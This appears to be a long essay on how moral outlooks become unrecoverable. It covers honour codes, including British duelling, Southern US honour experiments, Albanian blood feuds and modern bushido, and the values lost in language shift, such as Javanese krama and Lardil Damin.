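In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams studied an outlook that he was sure nobody could return to. "We cannot live with the ancient Greeks", he wrote. He thought it important to remember how different they were, but he also thought that scholars had misidentified the differences. Some had described the early Greeks as having a shame culture, in which people worried about what others saw, and had treated modern guilt as a more mature development. Williams called this picture "progressivist" and proposed to stress "some unacknowledged similarities" instead, as quoted in the New York Review of Books.

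Williams's main example was *aidos*, the Greek word that scholars usually translate as "shame". As Fricker explains, he argued that *aidos* did not depend on getting caught, because a Greek who felt it had already internalized the onlooker's view. Oedipus, for example, blinds himself when he learns that he has killed his father and married his mother, but he still cannot escape his own view of himself.

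Readers can still recover this outlook's way of thinking about unintended harm, but not the practices that surrounded it. Nobody can now become, as Oedipus did, a polluted man whose presence brings plague on a city. Williams's earlier essay *Moral Luck* gives a modern example of unintended harm, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels something that no bystander feels. His friends will rightly tell him that he is not to blame, but that does not explain why they would think worse of him if he felt only what a bystander did. Sophocles's audience would probably have found the driver's reaction less puzzling than modern readers do.

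Williams invites readers to take ancient Greek thought seriously enough to reconsider their own, as *The Subject of Virtue* (2013) puts it, but he does not suggest that they try to think or act like ancient Greeks. This makes Fricker's line harder to draw, because the Greeks now look like partners in deliberation. She could answer that modern readers learn about themselves from the Greeks without deciding whether to accept Greek values. But suppose the driver reads Sophocles, decides that his own reaction makes sense and goes to see the child's parents. An outlook he could never adopt has then helped to change what he does.

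## Honour codes that ended and honour codes that returned

Williams thought that nobody could now live as a medieval samurai. Other honour codes have also ended, but some have returned. British gentlemen gave up duelling in the middle of the nineteenth century, and the practice has not revived. In northern Albania, a communist dictatorship suppressed the blood feud for more than forty years, but families were killing for honour again soon after the dictatorship fell. Duelling is a good candidate for an unrecoverable practice in Britain, whereas the Albanian feud had at most been dormant.

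### How an honour code works

In an interview with Big Think, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah says that having a sense of honour means caring whether one is entitled to respect under a code. The respect that counts comes from a man's peers, who live by the same code. If someone insults him in front of them and he does nothing, they will conclude that anyone can insult him safely. The insult therefore injures him even if it is false and he doesn't mind it. He has a duty to answer it, and his peers decide what counts as an answer. Psychologists contrast such honour cultures with dignity cultures. *Honour across borders* (2025) describes dignity cultures as ones in which people's sense of their own worth hardly depends on what others think of them.

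The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, in *The code of Honour*, says that moral philosophers commonly treat honour as a state of the individual conscience, roughly the absence of self-reproach. Duellists defended a different kind of honour, which a castaway could not have because it depends on other people. The philosopher Tamler Sommers, quoted in the online review *Book Review*, writes that honour "is real only when people recognize and acknowledge it".

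One person cannot keep an honour code alone. Suppose an accountant in Leeds decides that a colleague's joke has dishonoured him, and challenges the colleague to a duel. The colleague loses nothing by refusing, since nobody in the office will think him a coward. The accountant's friends won't act as seconds, and will worry about him if they hear about the challenge. He could still shoot his colleague, but that would be murder, and nobody would call it a duel.

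The values people attribute to their neighbours may matter more than the values they privately hold. Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor?"*, surveyed more than 8,000 students and adults. Mediterranean samples differed from others in several habits of thought. These differences tracked the honour values people thought were normal in their society rather than the ones they held themselves.

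### The end of duelling in Britain

Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) examines why the British stopped duelling when they did. Gentlemen had gone on duelling for generations despite familiar objections. The law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, clergymen condemned the practice, and anyone could see that the better shot was not always in the right.

Appiah's main example is a duel of March 1829 between the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, and the Earl of Winchilsea. Wellington's government was about to let Roman Catholics sit in Parliament. Winchilsea publicly accused Wellington of treacherously plotting to destroy the Protestant constitution, as Dolphin relates in *Gentlemanly Satisfaction*. Wellington challenged him, and they met in Battersea Fields in London. The duke fired and missed, Winchilsea fired into the air, and Winchilsea's second then produced a written apology.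 Winchilsea had already accepted that he was in the wrong, but if he had apologised before he faced a pistol, other gentlemen might have thought he was afraid.

Both men kept their honour by the old standard, but many others found the affair funny. Inside Story's review of Appiah's book describes the mockery and cartoons that followed. Appiah told Big Think that honour changed from something men had to defend by duelling into something "that it was ridiculous to challenge someone to a duel for".

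Ridicule could deter duellists where the law had failed because they fought to win respect. A duellist risked his life to show that he valued his honour more, and the added risk of hanging only made his courage more impressive. But if people laughed at him for fighting, he gained no respect. The Victorian Web also attributes the decline of duelling more to public pressure than to the courts.

The public that judged duels had grown as well. Newspapers described duels to readers who were not gentlemen and had no reason to admire duelling. According to Inside Story, men of the lower orders also began to describe their own quarrels in the language of duelling. A gentleman fought only his equals, so by accepting a challenge he acknowledged the other man as a gentleman. Once shop assistants were fighting duels too, a duel no longer showed that anyone was a gentleman.

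Ridicule was probably only one reason duelling ended. Opposition had been growing throughout the eighteenth century, and duellists had moved to secluded places with few onlookers. Men had also begun to defend their reputations in the newspapers and in court. Wellington and Winchilsea duelled late in this long decline, and people tend to laugh at customs they have already stopped respecting, so the cartoons may have been partly a symptom of the decline.

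Inside Story's reviewer concludes that honour "was no less important, but duelling had ceased to be honourable". British gentlemen had lost a practice and the authority behind it, but not honour as a whole. Later generations could still understand the duel, since anyone who watches a costume drama can see why the hero feels unable to refuse a challenge. But nobody in Britain has the means to bring duelling back, because that would require assembling a class of men who cared more about one another's good opinion than about their own lives, and then persuading everyone else to admire them for it.

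### Berger on honour and dignity

In his essay "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor" (1970), the sociologist Peter Berger argued that much more than the duel had disappeared. Modern people, he thought, hardly understand a complaint about wounded honour, and the law offers little remedy for an insult unless it also does some other harm. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes his contrast between honour and dignity, the idea that replaced it. Honour is "a direct expression of status", which unites social equals and sets them apart from their inferiors, whereas dignity belongs to people's "intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles".

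Berger explained the change by how people came to think of themselves. A knight in a stable feudal order learned who he was from his role, so anyone who called him a bad knight attacked the man himself. Modern people change jobs, towns and social circles, and they come to see a role as something like a costume, with the real person underneath. In a later essay, Berger (1985) describes the belief that what I am to myself is most real to me as specifically modern. An insult can still be unpleasant for someone who believes this, or cost him money, but it cannot change who he is.

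If Berger is right, honour should survive wherever people still identify with their roles, and he said it did among army officers and in old professions such as law and medicine. He thought some new form of honour might return, and hoped it would, but he did not expect anyone to restore the old codes. The word "obsolescence" in his title is therefore stronger than his conclusion.

The argument explains well why a challenge would sound absurd in an office in Leeds, but it is less convincing about modern people in general. *The Meaning of Honor*, in The New York Sun, describes the views of the writer James Bowman, who goes further than Berger and speaks of a "post-honor society" in which the word has almost disappeared from everyday use. But people can stop using a word and keep the concern behind it. A teenager who has probably never spoken of his honour may still hit someone for "disrespecting"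 him in front of his friends. The concept of honour may have outlasted the word, which is the reverse of what Anscombe described.

### Insults in a Michigan corridor

The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett expected an insult from a stranger to trouble a prosperous American student if he came from the South, although on Berger's account it should not trouble him much. They thought white southerners had inherited a culture of honour from settlers who had herded animals on the lawless fringes of Britain and then on the American frontier. A herdsman there needed a reputation for hitting back because thieves could steal all his wealth in a night and the sheriff was far away.

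*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments with 83, 173 and 148 white male students at the University of Michigan. Students counted as southern if they had lived in the South for at least six years. Each student carried a form down a narrow corridor, where an assistant was working at a filing cabinet. For some students, the assistant slammed the drawer shut, bumped them with his shoulder and called them an "asshole". The others walked past undisturbed.

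In the first experiment, the students then finished a story in which a man at a party keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted ended it with violence or a threat of violence, compared with 20% of those who had not. Among northerners, the figures were 41% and 55%. In the second experiment, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and by 33% to 42% in the other groups. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in the others.

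The third experiment included a game of "chicken". A man who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds walked down the middle of the corridor, leaving no room to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted politely gave way when he was 108 inches away, while those who had been insulted kept going until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

After meeting a man who had seen the insult, some students guessed what he thought of them. Southerners guessed that he thought them less manly, though they did not rate themselves any lower. They evidently felt that the insult had damaged them in his eyes, as one would expect if honour is standing among peers. But in the game of chicken, it made little difference whether anyone had witnessed the insult. Perhaps southerners had learned to imagine an audience when there was none, as Williams thought the Greeks had.

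The evidence from the experiments now looks fairly weak. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) compared the original results with the account in a textbook Nisbett co-wrote. According to the textbook, insulted southerners flashed with anger, but the difference in anger was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. The hormone results only just reached significance. The second experiment used different stories and found no effect on how students expected them to end. Several other measures also showed no effect, including how large an electric shock students volunteered to take. Only the game of chicken gave a clear result, and the audit reported no known attempt to repeat the experiments.

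*Individual differences explain regional differences in honor-related outcomes* (2018) reuses the original measures with southern and northern men, and attributes the regional gap to how strongly each man believed in masculine honour. According to the review article *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* (2022), researchers have linked threats to honour with aggression among Turkish and Dutch-Turkish participants.

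Death certificates provide better evidence that such codes last. Larsen, Lenz and Mikkelborg (2025), in *Migration and the persistence of violence*, compared white Americans of similar ages who had moved to the same state from different places. Those born in states that had been violent in the 1930s were more likely to die by homicide wherever they went. About half of the difference between birth states persisted among people who had moved in 1959–61, and about 30% in 2000–17. Around 1960, Kentuckians who had moved to Ohio and Indiana died by homicide at a rate of 5.3 per 100,000, compared with 1.8 for locals.

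Honour is only one possible reason, and Larsen and colleagues call their evidence for it suggestive. In a preregistered survey, migrants from historically violent states were more likely to say that a real man does not back down, and that their friends back home would answer a slight with force. The extra risk of homicide appeared mainly in the larger groups of migrants and hardly at all in the smaller ones. The estimates are imprecise, but an honour code is presumably easier to keep among people from the same place.

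A code can also survive because people misjudge one another. *U.S. Southern and Northern Differences In Perceptions of Norms about Aggression* (2008) found that southern men were especially likely to overestimate how aggressive their peers were. A man who privately thinks fighting is stupid may still fight if he thinks his friends would despise him for walking away, and his friends may be making the same mistake about him. Such a code could collapse quickly once people discovered what the others thought. The cartoons of Wellington may have helped some gentlemen discover this.

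### The return of blood feud in Albania

The Kanun is the customary law of the northern Albanian mountains. Tradition attributes it to Lekë Dukagjini, a fifteenth-century nobleman. People passed it on largely by word of mouth until a Franciscan priest, Shtjefën Gjeçovi, collected its rules, which appeared as a book in 1933. It covers marriage, property and hospitality as well as killing. When a man kills another, the victim's family must take a life from the killer's family. Global Initiative's *Blood feuds in Albania exploited by criminal groups* explains that the custom developed to protect families where there was no strong state, because anyone who thought of killing knew the victim's family would retaliate.

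The communists who took power in Albania in the 1940s severely punished feuding under the Kanun, the traditional code of customary law. After they fell, the new government was weak and corrupt, and families in the north resumed feuding. Fair Observer reports that people could often bribe judges to reduce a prison sentence, even for murder. One interviewee said that the rule of law was best, but that "when the law fails, the Kanun is the other path."

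The feud may never have stopped entirely. Governments in the capital had hardly controlled the northern mountains before the communists came, and some villagers may have followed the Kanun in secret throughout their rule. Even if they did not, the interruption lasted less than a lifetime. A man who was twenty in 1945 was in his mid-sixties when the regime collapsed, and he could tell his grandsons what the rules were and which family owed them blood.

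Nobody knows exactly how many people blood feuds now affect. ACQJ's *The "orders" of the Canon of Lek Dukagjin are still applied*, written shortly before 2025, cites one association's estimate that about 290 families are at risk. Another association counted 138 families confined to their homes between 2005 and 2015, 80 of them in the municipality of Shkodra, and expected its next survey to find more. According to the same article, courts have convicted more than 150 people of blood-feud murder since the 1990s. Tirana Times cites a police count of 225 such murders over fourteen years. Campaigners have generally given higher figures than the government. Fair Observer cites British Embassy research that found feuds are largely confined to remote mountain areas.

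The rules have changed. People usually describe the old Kanun as exempting women and children and as letting elders arrange truces and reconciliations. BBC's *The children trapped by Albania's blood feuds* describes Niko, a thirteen-year-old who could be killed for things that happened before he was born, and whose teacher travels to him by road and boat because he cannot safely go to school. Criminal groups have also learned to exploit feuds. But some avengers evidently still respect the Kanun's rule against killing a man in his own house, since families like Niko's stay indoors for protection.

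Mediators still use the Kanun to reconcile families, so some Albanian writers on restorative justice exaggerate when they say that the feud survived and the Kanun's law of mediation did not. One mediator, Adem Isufi, told Euronews Albania (2025) that the Kanun reconciles families better than state law does. It makes sense that the killing would return more readily than the peacemaking, because one angry family can restart a feud by itself, while a reconciliation needs the agreement of both families and of elders they both trust.

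Activists trying to end the feuds have also changed the word for a revenge killing. Villagers in the Shala valley call it "the taking of the blood", or use a word that means taking what is justly owed. The activists call it brother-killing, as if all Albanians were one family. If that word catches on, people will see a man who kills for his family's honour as having done something shameful to his own kin.

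### Bushido after the samurai

Bushido, "the way of the warrior", can look like another code that returned. Japan's government abolished the samurai class and its privileges in the 1870s. A generation later, Japanese writers were celebrating bushido as the soul of the nation.

The historian Oleg Benesch (2014), in *Inventing the Way of the Samurai*, argues that bushido was mostly a modern invention. In the 1880s, many Japanese regarded the former samurai as relics. The country was modernising fast, and its thinkers were looking for something distinctively Japanese. Benesch says the first of them to describe bushido drew far more on Victorian ideas of chivalry and the gentleman than on the historical samurai. Nitobe Inazō's *Bushido*, published in English in 1900, became the most famous account, but Japanese essayists had been discussing the subject since the late 1880s (The Japan Times, 2016).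 Benesch dates the first great boom in bushido to 1894–1905, from the start of Japan's war with China to the end of its war with Russia.

Bushido's content changed to suit its new purpose. Columbia University's *The Modern Re-invention of Bushido* explains that earlier writers treated loyalty to one's lord as central. Modern writers said a man owed this loyalty to his country or his emperor, and some prominent Christians said he owed it to Jesus. A samurai's lord had known him and could reward or disgrace him in front of other retainers, which an emperor could not do for millions of subjects.

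According to Columbia University's account, bushido survived into modern Japan, though with a good deal of invention. Benesch allows less continuity. Many of the new leaders had been samurai, so plenty of people in 1890 could remember the old life at least as well as Albanians in 1991 could remember theirs. But Japan no longer had lords and retainers, and it had an effective government with courts and a conscript army, so the old code had nothing left to regulate. The new bushido had authority for many people, but the samurai had not lived by it.

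### Why some codes can return

*Honor in the Wild* (2023) argues that honour norms emerge where police and courts are weak or absent, because a reputation for retaliating keeps attackers away. Albania in the 1990s fits this well. Britain after 1829 also fits, because a gentleman who no longer duelled could sue for libel.

An honour code may need lawless conditions to begin, or to begin again, but people can keep it going for a long time without them. The American frontier disappeared long ago, but some southerners apparently still feel that they must answer an insult. *Honor Values as Identity Content* (2024) observes that people often go on endorsing honour after the conditions that made it necessary have changed. Parents who don't know that their ancestors herded cattle can still teach their sons not to back down.

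Families are also better at preserving a code than social classes are. An Albanian is born into a family that will shame him if he does not avenge his brother, and he can't easily exchange it for another. British gentlemen depended on the opinion of a class whose boundaries had become vague, so a man who disliked duelling could find other respectable people who agreed with him. The feud also lapsed for half a lifetime at most, while nobody alive in Britain has known a duellist. The detailed handbooks that duellists left are not enough to make up for this, because the accountant in Leeds could follow one exactly without gaining anybody's respect.

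Pitt-Rivers, whom Cohen and colleagues quote, wrote that the code of honour "re-emerges" whenever people question or ignore the authority of the law. If the British state collapsed, some Britons would probably start to avenge insults, but they would be more likely to form gangs than to appoint seconds and fight duels. Honour in general seems to be either active or dormant almost everywhere, but a particular code can still become unrecoverable. The Crow similarly lost a warrior's courage but kept a more general kind.

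### What honour gave, and who paid for it

In *Why Honor Matters*, Sommers (2018) argues that western societies lost a good deal when they rejected honour. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, he thinks these societies have become too atomised, risk-averse, officious and punitive. In his view, honour binds people to a community and gives them a reason to be brave. It also lets victims and offenders settle matters themselves, flexibly and locally, instead of leaving the decision to a court. Sommers does not defend feuds or the subjection of women, and he would allow honour only within the limits of human rights and liberal principles.

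Hot Air's *Does honor matter?* (2018) replies that nearly all of his examples come from groups of men, and that honour is traditionally something "that women pay the price for". It says that honour killings, in which men murder a daughter or sister to save the family's reputation, may be the purest expression of what honour means. Rutgers' *Execution by Family*, a review of the sociologist Mark Cooney's book on such killings, says that in their pure form the family plans them together and the surrounding community approves. Like duellists, the killers want respect from their peers and get it.

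Sommers has a partial answer. The same review points out that some cultures of honour do not have this kind of violence. But the victims are often people who never accepted the code, such as a murdered daughter or a boy like Niko. Berger saw something valuable in honour, but he wrote in 1985 that a moral revolution had freed people from collective responsibility for what their tribe had done, though it has not yet freed Niko.

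People also probably could not recover only the parts of an honour code that Sommers admires. He values local justice and reconciliation, and the Kanun once provided both. When northern Albanians revived it, they recovered the duty to kill more easily than the means of making peace.

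## What goes when a language is no longer spoken

People in Britain can still read an old duelling handbook because it was written in English. Many communities elsewhere have changed their language as well as their customs, and a grandmother's words for what people owe each other may mean nothing to her grandchildren. Linguists call it language shift when a community stops passing its language to its children and adopts another. Campaigners for endangered languages often say that a whole worldview dies with each one. If this holds for moral outlooks, many values will become unrecoverable this century.

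### How a community stops speaking its language

People usually give up a language in some parts of their lives before they give it up altogether. Hale, Krauss and colleagues (1992) describe this among the Hualapai of Arizona in *Endangered Languages*, a set of essays in the journal *Language*. Schools taught Hualapai children in English. They went on speaking English after they left school, and when they married they spoke it to their children. Many people, including some teachers, believed that Hualapai could not express abstract ideas and so did not belong in a classroom.

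In 1982 interviewers visited 59 homes to ask about 157 pupils at the local school. They found that 92% of the pupils came from homes where Hualapai was the main language. But the children spoke mostly English, even at home, while the adults around them spoke Hualapai. If the interviewers had asked only about the main language of each household, they would have missed the children's shift to English.

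Michael Krauss, a linguist in Alaska, calls a language moribund once children no longer learn it as their mother tongue, however many adults still speak it. The number of speakers can therefore be a poor guide to whether a language is endangered. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) note in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* that Domari has over a quarter of a million speakers and is endangered, whereas Neko, in Papua New Guinea, has only hundreds and is not.

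Transmission can also weaken gradually. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, about 90% of people over 75 used a regional language at the 2020 census, compared with 64% of children aged two to nine, according to ANTARA's *Penggunaan bahasa daerah Aceh mulai ditinggalkan generasi muda*.

Eventually only a few old people still speak the language. *When Languages Die* (2007) reports that 204 languages had fewer than ten speakers in 2005, and another 344 had between ten and 99. Alf Palmer was the last fluent speaker of Warrungu, in north-eastern Australia. He told the linguist Tsunoda that the language would die with him, and that he would teach Tsunoda everything he knew, "so put it down properly". Palmer could still explain what a Warrungu word meant, but he had no other fluent speaker to praise or scold with it.

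Linguists disagree about why parents stop passing on their language. Mufwene, in *Language Endangerment*, argues that they are mostly adapting to the economy. Native Americans needed English to get jobs off the reservations, and they found it a burden to keep up a second language that brought few economic advantages. Dutch and German died out as everyday languages in the United States for similar reasons, although both had long written traditions. Mufwene doubts that schooling or a loss of pride matters as much as other linguists suppose.

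Bromham and colleagues tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment on 6,511 languages, and their results support him only in part. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads, which fits his view, since roads take people to work in towns. But they were also more endangered in countries where people spent longer at school, and national wealth did not explain this. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered on average, so contact with neighbours did not seem harmful in itself. These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34% of the variation.

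### Counts and forecasts

Bromham and colleagues classed 37% of the languages in their study as threatened or worse. About one in eight of these had no first-language speakers left. They cite estimates that nearly half of the world's roughly 7,000 documented languages are endangered. All such figures are rough, because the line between a language and a dialect is unclear and records of speaker numbers are patchy in places such as Australia. Bromham and colleagues left out signed languages because they had too little information about most of them.

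Forecasts vary even more. In 1992 Krauss predicted that the coming century would bring "either the death or the doom" of 90% of languages. He based this on an estimate that about 600 of some 6,000 languages had enough speakers or official support to last. By 2007, according to *When Languages Die*, many linguists expected about half to survive until 2101. Bromham and colleagues predict that at least 1,500 languages, less than a quarter of those they studied, will lose their last first-language speakers by the end of the century unless people intervene.

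These predictions are closer than they look. Krauss counted languages that children will have stopped learning as well as languages with no speakers. Bromham and colleagues count only languages with no speakers, and they assume that parents who reliably pass on a language today will continue to do so. Their figure is therefore probably too low, unless revival programmes have a good deal of success. The computer scientist Davis (2026) says only, in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, that a large fraction of about 7,000 languages will probably disappear within a few decades.

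### Respect in Javanese

Javanese has over 80 million speakers, but Ravindranath and Cohn argue that even a language of this size can be at risk. Its system of speech levels, which use different words for ordinary things, is already in trouble. People use the plain level, *ngoko*, with friends of their own age, and the respectful level, *krama*, with elders, superiors and people they do not know well. "Go", for example, can be *lunga*, *kesah* or *tindak*. Speakers have to consider the social standing of everyone involved to choose correctly, as The Conversation's *Javanese millennials in Indonesia embrace local language varieties their way* explains.

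An English speaker who tells her father to come and eat can add a mark of respect or leave it out. A Javanese speaker has to choose a verb for eating, and her choice shows how she regards him. If she says *mangan*, she talks about him as she would about a schoolfriend. If she says *dahar*, she treats him as someone above her, and saying the word is itself the respectful act.

Phasa and Andriani (2026), in *Internal Language Shift in Javanese Speech Levels*, studied the 23 children aged seven to ten in Jetak, a village in East Java, and observed six of them closely. The children mostly mixed ngoko with Indonesian, the national language, and hardly ever used krama, even with older people. When a 54-year-old neighbour asked a nine-year-old boy about a phone, he answered "uwis, tapi elek" ("already, but it's bad"). The krama answer would have been "sampun, nanging risak", but he probably did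 not know those words. All 23 children said they often used "subscribe", "spam" and "unboxing".

One evening's exchange in the study shows how children fail to learn krama even when their parents still care about it. A mother asked her ten-year-old to tell the father that the food was ready. The child called out to him using *mangan*, then switched to *maem*, another casual word for eating. The mother objected, though she had used *maem* herself when she gave the instruction. Phasa and Andriani say that the child then corrected the word to *dahar* and knew that it was the one for parents, but could not say which words belonged to ngoko and which to krama. Parents in Jetak think of krama as good manners but do not teach it systematically, so children find out that they have made a mistake without learning which word to use instead.

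Twenty-three children in one village are too small a sample to generalize to Java, but researchers have found much the same elsewhere. In 1998, Joseph Errington reported a loss of krama in the cities of Yogyakarta and Surakarta. *The Javanese language at risk* (Vander Klok, 2019) found that ngoko was stable but krama was at risk in another East Javanese village. In the survey *Exploring Teenager's Language Attitudes towards Javanese Language*, 41.7% of respondents were fluent in ngoko and only 4.7% in krama.

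Mufwene points out that two ways of speaking can coexist for a long time if people use them for different purposes, as speakers of Appalachian English do with the standard variety. This may explain why krama is disappearing first. Indonesian competes directly with krama because both are suitable for talking politely to people outside one's circle, whereas friends can go on joking in ngoko. But this competition can't be the whole explanation, because the villagers in Vander Klok's study were replacing krama with ngoko, not Indonesian.

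It is less clear how much moral content is disappearing with krama. According to *Questioning Javanese Language Value and Vitality with Its Millions of Speakers*, the language's values rest mostly on this neglected level. But people can show respect in other ways. *Preserving Social Harmony*, an Indonesian university's account of some multilingual webinars (FISIP UBB), describes speakers who softened requests with *mungkin* ("perhaps") and inserted krama words into Indonesian sentences. They still valued sparing other people's feelings after changing language.

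Still, "perhaps" softens a request to anybody, and does not show whether the person ranks above or below the speaker. A child who never learns krama can be considerate, but cannot easily give an uncle the exact degree of respect his age and position call for. Some families may no longer want that. Phasa and Andriani think that parents and children have become more informal, and that polite language can distance them from each other. In those homes, people may have given up the deference before the words. The order seems to be reversed in the home of the mother who objected to *mangan*.

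Krama can still be recovered, since many older Javanese speak it. But the teenagers in the survey mentioned being afraid of misusing Javanese, and a beginner who gets a word of krama wrong may offend the person he wants to honour. Speaking Indonesian is safer, so he may never get the practice he needs.

### Damin, a vocabulary for people in one's debt

Another community, the Lardil of Mornington Island in northern Australia, lost a whole vocabulary of obligation while its ordinary language was still in use. Kenneth Hale, a linguist at MIT, describes this second vocabulary, called Damin, in his contribution to the 1992 essays. Men learned it during an advanced stage of initiation. When speaking it, they kept Lardil grammar but replaced every word with one of fewer than 200 Damin words, whose meanings were general enough to express almost anything. One word covered "I", "we" and every other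 group that included the speaker.

A newly initiated man owed a ritual debt to the people who had taken part in his initiation. Until he repaid it, he had to speak to them in Damin instead of ordinary Lardil, so he acknowledged the debt whenever he spoke to them, whatever the subject.

The mission that ran the island in the early twentieth century banned initiation. After that, no young man could incur the debt, and none learned Damin. Hale was studying Lardil there in 1960 when he heard that a few old men still knew Damin. The last fluent user died some years before Hale wrote the essay. Hale thought the Lardil could start a new Damin tradition from recordings, and that this would be exciting, but he considered "the cultural context of the original tradition" to be "irrecoverable". A young man who learned all the words from Hale's notes could talk about hunting or the weather in Damin without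 incurring the debt that learning it once created.

### Counting what only one language community knows

People can seldom check the claim that something unique disappears with every language, but Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021) found a way to do so for medicinal knowledge. In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, they used records of medicinal plants from North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea, which covered 3,597 species, 12,495 medicinal uses and 236 Indigenous languages, according to Language Log's *Indigenous languages and medicinal knowledge*. For each use, they counted the languages whose speakers knew of it.

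Over 75% of the uses were known in only one language. Public Health Post's *When Language is Lost*, which charts the same data, gives the figure as 73%. One use was known in 30 languages, but almost all the others were known in fewer than five.

Cámara-Leret and Bascompte then checked which of the languages and plants were threatened. Swiss Plant Science Web's *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* reports that in North America and Amazonia, over 86% of the knowledge found in only one language was in a threatened language. In New Guinea the figure was 31%. Fewer than 5% of the plant species were threatened, so most of the plants will probably outlast the people who know how to use them.

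The count of unique remedies depends on what earlier researchers happened to write down. If a botanist asked one village about fevers and never asked the next, a remedy known in both would look unique to the first. A healer also doesn't forget which bark to use when she starts speaking Spanish. The study shows that rare knowledge and threatened languages are found in the same communities, but not that people lose the knowledge because they lose the words.

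Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of moral concepts. It would be much harder to do, because researchers can't show a moral concept to speakers of different languages as they can a plant. The nearest substitute would be to ask speakers of many languages to sort a fixed list of situations, such as a guest refusing food or a son interrupting his father, under their own words. This would apply McDowell's test of understanding on a large scale. But whoever wrote the list would tend to leave out situations that mattered only to people they had never met; few researchers interested in Crow war honours, for example, would have thought to ask about elephants.

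### Does each language hold a moral world?

The idea that languages contain different worlds owes much to the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, who claimed that Native American languages express a radically different view of time. Davis notes that other scholars discredited this claim long ago. There is good experimental evidence for the weaker claim that people's native language measurably influences how they think, but most of the effects are small.

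Russian has separate words for light and dark blue. In one experiment, people saw a blue square above two others and had to say which of the lower two matched it. Russian speakers answered 124 milliseconds faster on average when the wrong square had a different Russian colour name from the other two, while English speakers showed no such effect. In a second experiment, Spanish speakers found it easier to remember that an apple was called Patricia than that it had a man's name, because the Spanish word for apple is feminine. Neither experiment involved moral judgement, so they give little support to the claim that languages differ morally, though they do not refute it.

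The linguist Suzanne Romaine, whom Davis quotes, makes a better case for the strong claim. An old Hawaiian name for sulphur, *kūkae pele*, means "Pele's excrement", after the volcano goddess. A creeping grass is named after the dung of the pig demigod who courted her. Romaine thinks such names express a view of people as related to the natural world, which the borrowed word for sulphur, *sulufura*, does not. Davis wonders whether they are more than colourful myths that people could tell as well in English.

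He is probably right that English speakers can tell the myths. But a child growing up with the older Hawaiian words would have heard Pele's name whenever somebody asked for a match, because *kūkae pele* also meant "match", whereas an English-speaking child has to be interested enough to look her up. People who change language may therefore keep all their beliefs and still pass fewer of them on.

Inferring values directly from vocabulary is risky in any case. Damin had one verb for acts that do harm, such as hitting, biting and shooting, and another for most other acts. The second verb covered the Lardil words for stealing, giving and speaking. Anyone who concluded from this that the Lardil thought theft was harmless would be guessing what the verbs were for.

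Communities can also carry a value into a new language, often by keeping a few words from the old one. Many Jewish families in Leeds spoke Yiddish a few generations ago and now speak English, but religious ones still mourn in stages and call the first seven days *shiva*. Similarly, the webinar speakers put krama words into Indonesian. In Jetak and on Mornington Island, by contrast, people kept speaking the language but stopped using the words. These cases make the strong claim hard to maintain, because the values seem to depend more on whether people continue a practice than on which language they speak.

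Language shift does more damage to understanding. If Raz was right that people learn values largely through personal contact, a grandchild who cannot follow her grandmother's conversation has lost her best teacher. Records could partly make up for this, but about a third of the 1,500 languages that Bromham and colleagues expect to disappear have little or no documentation. Seifart (2018) adds that linguists have recorded far more speech than they have transcribed and need to pay more attention to meaning and social setting. A Javanese word list might translate both *mangan* and *dahar* as "eat" and omit that *dahar* shows respect for the person eating.

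### Whether outsiders should resist

Krauss urged linguists not only to record languages but also to lobby governments, as conservationists do, and to help communities produce textbooks and television programmes. For comparison, he noted that about 7% of mammal species were officially listed as endangered or threatened. He warned that unless linguists changed their priorities, theirs might be remembered as the only science that "presided obliviously" over the disappearance of 90% of its subject. Hale argued that the loss of languages was part of a wider loss of intellectual diversity, as dominant cultures overwhelmed smaller ones.

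Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who had worked in several African countries, replied in the same volume of the journal with *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged 1992). He praised his colleagues' work but said that many responsible linguists disagreed with them. Tanzania, for example, was striving for national unity and saw spreading Swahili as a major part of that effort. Tanzanians considered tribalism a threat, and Ladefoged thought it would be irresponsible for a linguist to do anything that even seemed to help preserve tribalism.

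Mufwene thinks linguists should have taken this reply more seriously. They had written at length about what people lose when they switch languages and very little about what they gain. Some of what a language preserves may also be morally bad. Davis quotes the philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, who gives "honorifics that perpetuate caste distinctions" as an example of something liberal campaigners may not be eager to save.

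Ladefoged's example does not carry over easily to other places. According to *Africa's Endangered Languages* (2017), most minority languages in sub-Saharan Africa face their most immediate threat from other local languages, and the threat from Swahili in Tanzania is an exception. In Australia and the Americas, colonisers' languages have done most of the damage, often backed by force. Davis thinks the case for outside support is clearest when a powerful group bans a language and punishes people for speaking it, as the English did with Irish and Welsh. Ladefoged's respect for speakers' choices does not justify accepting a shift they did not choose.

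It also doesn't count against helping people who want to keep their language. The Hualapai tribal council and elders backed the school programme, and a Hualapai teacher, Lucille Watahomigie, directed it. The dispute is about communities whose members would rather change languages. Outsiders have no right to make parents raise their children in a language that will keep them poor. But parents who change languages also decide for descendants who cannot be consulted. A mother who speaks English to her son this year can go back to Hualapai next year, but her great-grandchildren may have only what somebody recorded.

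Ladefoged had least reason to oppose the documentation part of Krauss's programme, because a dictionary does not oblige anyone to speak the language. Mufwene compares the result to "preserves in a jar", since writing a language down does not keep people speaking it. But a good record can at least show descendants how their great-grandparents used a word, including whom they would have offended by misusing it.

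## Revived languages and customs, and what counts as recovery

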